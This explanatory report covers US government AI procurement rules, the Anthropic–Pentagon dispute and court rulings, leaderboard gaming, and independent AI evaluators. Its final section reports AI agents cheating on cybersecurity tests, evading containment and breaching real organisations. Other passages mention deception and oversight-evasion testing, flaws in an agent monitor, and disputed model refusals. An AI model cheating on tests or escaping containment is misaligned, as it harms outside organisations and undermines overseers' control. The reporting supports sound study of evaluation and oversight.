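Other terms concerned the model's answers. An executive order already required agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the draft made these principles contract duties. The system would have to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If an agency ended a contract because the vendor broke these principles, the vendor would pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

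An agency can test truthfulness by comparing answers with verified facts, but people disagree about which answers are neutral. The only example of a dogma in the draft was one the administration opposed. A vendor could reasonably wonder whether the government's testers would look as hard for bias in the other direction.

The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request on the basis of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", although GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model. A vendor would therefore have had to stop enforcing its own usage rules, but refusals that the model had learned in training could remain. This distinction is hard to apply because a developer can put the same policy into a contract, a filter or the training.

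Finally, contractors could use only American AI systems, with no components that foreign entities had made, developed or controlled.

### The objections and the final clause

Companies objected to the draft's breadth. Mondaq (2026) pointed out that GSA had not explained what counted as foreign control of a component, and that contractors might have to renegotiate agreements with their model providers. On 17 June, GSA published a narrower version that replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models and pulled back from the licence for any lawful government purpose (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

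The June version still required political neutrality, and four civil-liberties and digital-rights groups told GSA that this was one of their main concerns. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association for government contractors, argued that developers who release their models' weights could not meet some of the duties that contractors had to pass down to them. It also asked for a phased introduction.

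GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describe the main changes.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
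| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Preference for American models | Preference for American models |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the "unbiased AI" principles | A detailed, mandatory duty to be truthful and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| 72-hour incident reports | Any confirmed or suspected information-security incident | Any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data | Incidents that affect the model and may affect government data |
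| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |

Vendors now have a weaker duty of neutrality, but the government can still enforce its own view of what neutrality means. Agencies may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase FedScoop's account does not define, and they can now suspend it without a performance problem. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could label content ideological and refuse to work with its maker. A vendor that fears suspension might adjust its model to suit what it guesses the testers want, even though the text requires only reasonable efforts.

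The final clause also kept some terms that could make systems safer. Vendors must still report a change that weakens guardrails within seven days. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors must give agencies practical means of human oversight and a summary of the recorded steps behind an answer. They must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it.

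GSA may have dropped the March rule against refusals based on company policy. The rule was part of the licence that GSA cut back in June, and neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk mentions it in describing the final clause. Both only summarise the clause, however, so the omission is weak evidence.

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor, like the product company in the benefits-office example, may depend on the developer to learn that the model has changed. The clause is also easy to change, because GSA issued it as a "deviation" from its regulations, which serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA (2026) instructs its purchasing staff to follow such deviations in place of the codified text.

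### California's order and the EU's model clauses

In March 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order telling state agencies to recommend new certifications for AI vendors that sell to the state. Vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, though these explanations could be as vague as many of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets. The order also let California review federal supply-chain designations itself instead of automatically following them, so a company that lost federal business because it restricted how its AI could be used could still sell to the state.

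The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI are a voluntary template for public bodies. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. One version is for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. The high-risk version follows the Act's requirements. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and meet agreed levels of accuracy and security.

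For a benefits office, the European clauses would do more than GSA's to address the error that matters most to a claimant, because they require the supplier to commit to a level of accuracy for the office's own purpose. GSA's clause does more to protect the government's data and its freedom to leave a supplier. GSA's buyers also have to use their clause, whereas a European office can omit the European ones if a supplier objects.

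### The two restrictions that Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

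Claude's commercial version has software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for the military was also looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

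In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

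On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's, include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

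Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

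In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets him exclude a source from national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that the department used this rarely invoked law instead of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary representing the Pentagon, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

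### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled largely for Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, but her ruling concerned the penalties it had imposed beyond that choice.

Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To establish this, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures even without the speech.

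Lin relied heavily on the government's words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had existed for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

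She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government's lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was their distrust of the company.

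Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before imposing the penalties, and that the § 3252 designation was arbitrary. The government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The challenge to the § 4713 designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges weighed a relatively contained financial risk to one company against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

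MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

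The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy. It also found that the company had received due process through prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

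The two rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, shows that the majority relied on the statutory phrase "otherwise manipulate". The judges read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a system, so Anthropic's motive did not matter. The statute Lin applied uses "otherwise subvert", which is much harder to apply to an honest disagreement.

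The courts also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin's strongest evidence concerned a model that was already running on military systems and that Anthropic could not alter. Katsas focused on training, when a developer can build in a refusal before the customer receives the model. Both descriptions can be true. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so the practical risk depends on how likely those tests are to find an unwanted refusal.

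The evidence of past refusals is also ambiguous. Lin examined one incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A critic of Anthropic can fairly answer that a military user might not have time for a fix. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company had no objection.

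The rulings conflict on why the government acted. Lin thought it imposed the penalties because of public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought it did so because of the refusal to sign. Hegseth's announcement mentioned both. He made his threat on 24 February, before Amodei publicly refused, which supports the majority's view that the contract term mattered. But the contract term alone does not easily explain the insults or the ban on unrelated business.

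For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin has blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's bar on all dealings with Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, written on 16 November, lists the case as ongoing and mentions no step at the Supreme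 Court.

### Who should decide which uses to permit

Supporters of the government's position argue that people who answer to the public should decide whether to adopt a lawful use of AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict the military by law, but neither can replace a developer's chief executive. Supporters also argue that soldiers need to know in advance that a system will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain, even if it never intends sabotage.

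The argument for the developer begins with its knowledge of the product. Anthropic had tested Claude and believed it would make unacceptable mistakes in autonomous warfare. Manufacturers often refuse to approve a product for a use it cannot perform safely. Anthropic also claimed much less authority than its opponents suggested. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him describing the two limits as concerning "high-level usage areas". Michael, however, recalled being told in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time if it wanted an exception. If his account is accurate, the company could have ended up ruling on an urgent operation, whatever it intended.

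The restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance need different defences. The weapons restriction rests largely on reliability. Anthropic's evidence on that deserves weight, but the Pentagon could run its own tests and might accept a risk that the company would not. The surveillance restriction is mainly a judgement about what the state should be allowed to do to its citizens. A developer has no special expertise in that, but it is free not to take part. The government's appeal to lawfulness is weaker here than it first appears, because Anthropic's complaint was that the law had fallen behind. The Americans whose data the military might collect have no part in the contract, and "all lawful uses" protects them only as far as the law does.

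A company's refusal does not necessarily amount to a veto. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with a transition, so Anthropic could withhold its own product but could not stop the military from using AI for these purposes. A company would have something closer to a veto if it were the only capable supplier, or if the military could not replace its model in time.

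An elected government can reasonably insist on deciding how its forces use AI, and a developer can reasonably decline to supply a particular use. These positions are compatible as long as either side can refuse a contract. If the government punishes a refusal by cutting the company off from other customers, the developer has no real choice about the terms. Congress could settle whether a particular use is allowed by passing a law, which would bind every vendor and agency regardless of who won a contract.

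### Purchasing power can add restrictions or remove them

The Pentagon obtained most of what it wanted before the dispute became public. Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-focused, had already accepted a looser usage policy for the military and then agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The public dispute was about the last two, so it can give the impression that developers usually resist. OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon reportedly included similar limits. In a leaked memo described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

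GSA's March draft would have required vendors to report any weakening of their guardrails, but it would also have forbidden refusals based on the vendors' policies. A government that buys a lot of AI can use the same contract to make developers more careful about accuracy and more permissive about surveillance. Buying more AI gives a government more influence over developers, but that influence does not necessarily make systems safer for the people they affect.

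### Whether government terms spread to other customers

Supporters of using public procurement to regulate often expect vendors to extend the government's terms to all customers, but whether a vendor does so depends on costs. In an invented example, a government contract earns a vendor $100 million a year in profit, before the $30 million a year it would cost to maintain a separate government version. The vendor would do better to extend the terms to everyone only if that reduced its profit from other customers by less than $30 million a year.

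| Change the government wants | Annual profit lost if every customer gets it | Vendor's cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| Show the source of every answer | $5 million | Change the product for everyone |
| Remove most refusals | $80 million | Build a separate government version |
| Remove most refusals, when a separate version would cost $150 million | $80 million | Change the product for everyone |
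| Remove most refusals, when a separate version would cost $150 million | $120 million | Refuse the contract |

A contract term set by a government spreads to other customers when they don't much mind it or when a second version of the model is expensive. This reasoning leaves out customers who object to the sale itself. Some of the people who boycotted ChatGPT objected in this way, even though the deal had not changed the app on their phones.

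Claude fits the second row. Anthropic loosened the rules for national security users in dedicated models that have their own usage policy, and kept its commercial safeguards for everyone else. The government's terms changed the models it uses, apparently without affecting other customers.

The final GSA clause is also less likely than the March draft to have effects beyond federal use. It does not cover AI that contractors use only for their own internal work, or products in which a language model is incidental. Contractors can't train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it, so much of what a model might learn from federal use cannot improve the version that other customers get. Contractors must still pass some duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Those duties could lead developers to write better change notices or build better data-export tools,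 which they would have little reason to withhold from other buyers.

The Anthropic dispute is much better evidence of a different kind of spread. After the ban, contractors outside defence began to reconsider their use of Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. The company estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. The government's influence came much more from its power over other companies' choice of supplier than from its own spending.

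That pressure changed which model some products ran on, but Anthropic did not drop the two restrictions. The pressure may have had more effect on companies that never reached a public dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a developer that expects to be punished for a restriction may not propose it. Such a decision would leave no refused contract or court record, so the public cases probably understate how much government buyers influence the limits developers set.

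## How evaluators' results affect release and adoption

Federal agencies can test the models they buy, but most buyers depend on tests run by others. Developers deciding whether a model is ready for release and regulators judging it afterwards also depend on such tests. All of them can usually disregard an evaluator's findings unless a contract or law prevents it. An evaluator's influence therefore depends on who receives the findings and what they are free to do with them.

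### Three kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Who uses the result | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | Buyers and users | Anyone |
| Outside tester of an unreleased model | The developer | The developer, unless it has promised otherwise |
| Auditor or verification body | Regulators, insurers, purchasers | Anyone whom no law or contract binds |

Public leaderboards rank models that people can already use. A buyer who shortlists the top five models is relying partly on the ranking to choose, even if she finds the scores confusing, as the city staff in Amsterdam did. Developers advertise high rankings, so a leaderboard can also affect how they train their next model.

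Outside testers of unreleased models usually report to the developer first. The developer can then fix a fault, add a safeguard, delay the release or go ahead anyway. OpenAI has given outside laboratories early versions of its models since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, evasion of oversight and offensive cyber skills. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by CAISI and AISI, the American and British government institutes, with "concrete improvements" in its systems. But OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its own testers' doubts.

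A tester that can publish its findings has some influence even when the developer disagrees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, can publish its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but can't make the company act on them. It reviewed part of the February report and expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with the updated review (METR, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic less in a later review. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

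Auditors and verification bodies check a company's claims for people outside it, and their findings have the most influence where a law requires these checks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American laws so far. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state recognise qualified verification organisations but does not require any developer or deployer to use one. A Californian benefits office could still require a verified product in its contract, and an insurer could ask for an audit before covering AI losses.

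### How a voting leaderboard turns votes into a ranking

The best-known voting leaderboard is LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The operator uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models, to turn these votes into scores. A statistical procedure finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard then puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess:

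P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A lead of about 70 points means that voters prefer the higher-ranked model 60% of the time, and a lead of 7 points means 51%. The formula can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each win has odds of 1.5 to 1. These multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time.

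The ranking shows which replies the site's visitors like on the prompts they choose to type. A visitor who doesn't know the income limit for food assistance may vote for a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Flattery can win votes for the same reasons it wins thumbs-up ratings.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the ranking was also unfair to some developers. They analysed about two million votes and found that a few companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model, then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

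Choosing the best of many scores can inflate a result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, so the model will appear to beat an equally good rival 53% of the time. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real.

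Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data developers got from the site. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, the 112% relative gain that the paper highlights. This result shows how much a model can adapt to one site's prompts, but it is little evidence of whether the model became more useful elsewhere. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose own models appear on the leaderboard, so they had both an interest in the dispute and direct experience of the system.

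LMArena, the operator, rejected the charge of unfairness. TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* (2025) quotes LMArena co-founder Ion Stoica describing the study as full of "inaccuracies". LMArena said that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that those who submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models, which the public could not check. A small laboratory may not be able to afford 27 versions, which weakens the first argument. New votes on the released version should gradually reduce the inflation in its score, but by then the developer may have had its launch publicity.

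In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 had placed second on LMArena's leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its policies. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month, LMArena indicated that it would change how it selects models for comparison, but it did not accept the call to publish private scores. LMArena also became a company that year, raised $100 million from investors, and began selling evaluations to developers whose models it ranks.

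### Why good testing depends on the developer

Anyone can test a released chatbot by typing questions into it, but an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaved in training, or whether the developer's monitoring would catch a dangerous action, needs records and systems that only the developer has. The developer therefore decides how thoroughly outsiders can evaluate its models.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that public reports on self-driving cars count crashes without showing how far the cars drove. Waymo's mileage data made it possible for one analysis to compare 7.14 million miles driven by its cars with human driving, but the company had an interest in the outcome. Likewise, an AI assistant with ten reported errors in 100,000 answers has a lower rate of reported errors than one with five in 10,000, but usually only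 the vendor knows how many answers each has given.

Depending on others for resources can affect an evaluator's work even if nobody censors it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling those resources were at most partly independent. They also cite earlier work suggesting that researchers who depend on industry may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

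METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can gain access to a company's internal evidence without being free to publish all of it. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. METR's main estimate, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. No outsider could have worked that out from the public product. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

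Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other companies speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This reason is serious but also commercially convenient, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed. METR did at least have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

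Redactions don't always matter this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A nonprofit evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still need their goodwill. METR is funded by donations and charges no fee, but NDTV notes that the companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering.

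### Three proposals for more independent evaluation

Researchers proposed three arrangements in 2026 that would give evaluators more access while limiting what the developer controls.

| | Frontier AI auditing | Embedded assessments | Independent verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Non-public information, in proportion to the confidence the audit claims | The same as comparable employees have | What is needed to judge a defined system in a defined use |
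| Payment and conflicts | Disclosed financial ties, cooling-off periods, new ways to pay | Independence terms agreed in advance | Separation of the payer from the evaluator, with outside oversight |
| Limits of the evidence | Stated assumptions; findings lapse when these no longer hold | Limits, uncertainties and important redactions published | Exclusions listed; no automatic transfer to other uses |

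Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to check the whole AI company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance, so that a reader can tell a quick check from a deep one. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

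They also propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They do not settle how auditors should be paid, but call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators see the same information as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, the company should agree or give a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would work continuously and publish at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it dislikes, and it would have to publish a response to the evaluators' recommendations. Serious unresolved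 concerns would go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if other mechanisms failed.

The evidence that outside testing works comes from small trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. The result is encouraging, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the trial covered a narrow range of activity.

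Kalkar and colleagues think embedding evaluators in companies gives the companies too much control over the terms of evaluation and concentrates on catastrophic risks at the expense of everyday ones. They propose independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would each check a particular service against set requirements. The report would list the version tested, the permitted uses, the people affected and anything left out of the review. A verified finding would not apply to a new version or a different office without another review.

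The two approaches would catch different faults. Evaluators embedded at the model's developer might discover that it hides mistakes from its supervisors, but they would have no reason to check the benefits office's rules. A verification body that tested the finished assistant could find the outdated income limit, but would probably miss a problem that appears only inside the developer's training system. Some of the people who wrote the auditing and verification papers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or may want to, so they would benefit if demand grew. Developers have an opposing interest in keeping their secrets. These competing interests are a good reason not to let either group set the rules alone.

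### How far the September pledges have gone

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI had.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public, but cannot veto METR's findings on risks. Reuters had reported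 days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first evaluator that Anthropic named, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for its work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard proposed in an earlier open letter from a group of evaluators, which argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

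OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors are two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, along with Apollo Research and Goodfire. The terms differ by assessor.

| Evaluator | Staff or duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of the company's risk assessors | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
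| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed questions, models and periods | Redactions; remarks by staff need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what its team will look for, including whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI chooses which employees the team can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*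 (2026) let Apollo say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the full report. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the incidents that led to the pledges began with models in internal testing.

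METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's position is less clear. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work for the company.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before it fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are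 right about the present terms, since one of the chosen evaluators agrees with them. It is still unclear whether the pilots will lead to broader access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

METR's November reports on Anthropic do not show what the new arrangement can produce, because McCandlish described that work as separate from the pledge.

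### Tests that reached real organisations

Some of the pressure for outside evaluators came from tests that had gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got around the restrictions. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July.

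METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. Even so, METR's August report established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

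Charnock and colleagues attribute this and similar incidents to weaknesses in the developers' own monitoring and containment. In a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and tightened its controls.

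On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. The test environments were supposed to be sealed. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and METR is investigating the incidents. Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models, was involved in some of the year's misconfigured evaluations.

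The organisations that these models reached had not agreed to take part in a test. Like the claimant in the benefits office, they count as affected people, but the harm to them came from a test of whether a model was dangerous.

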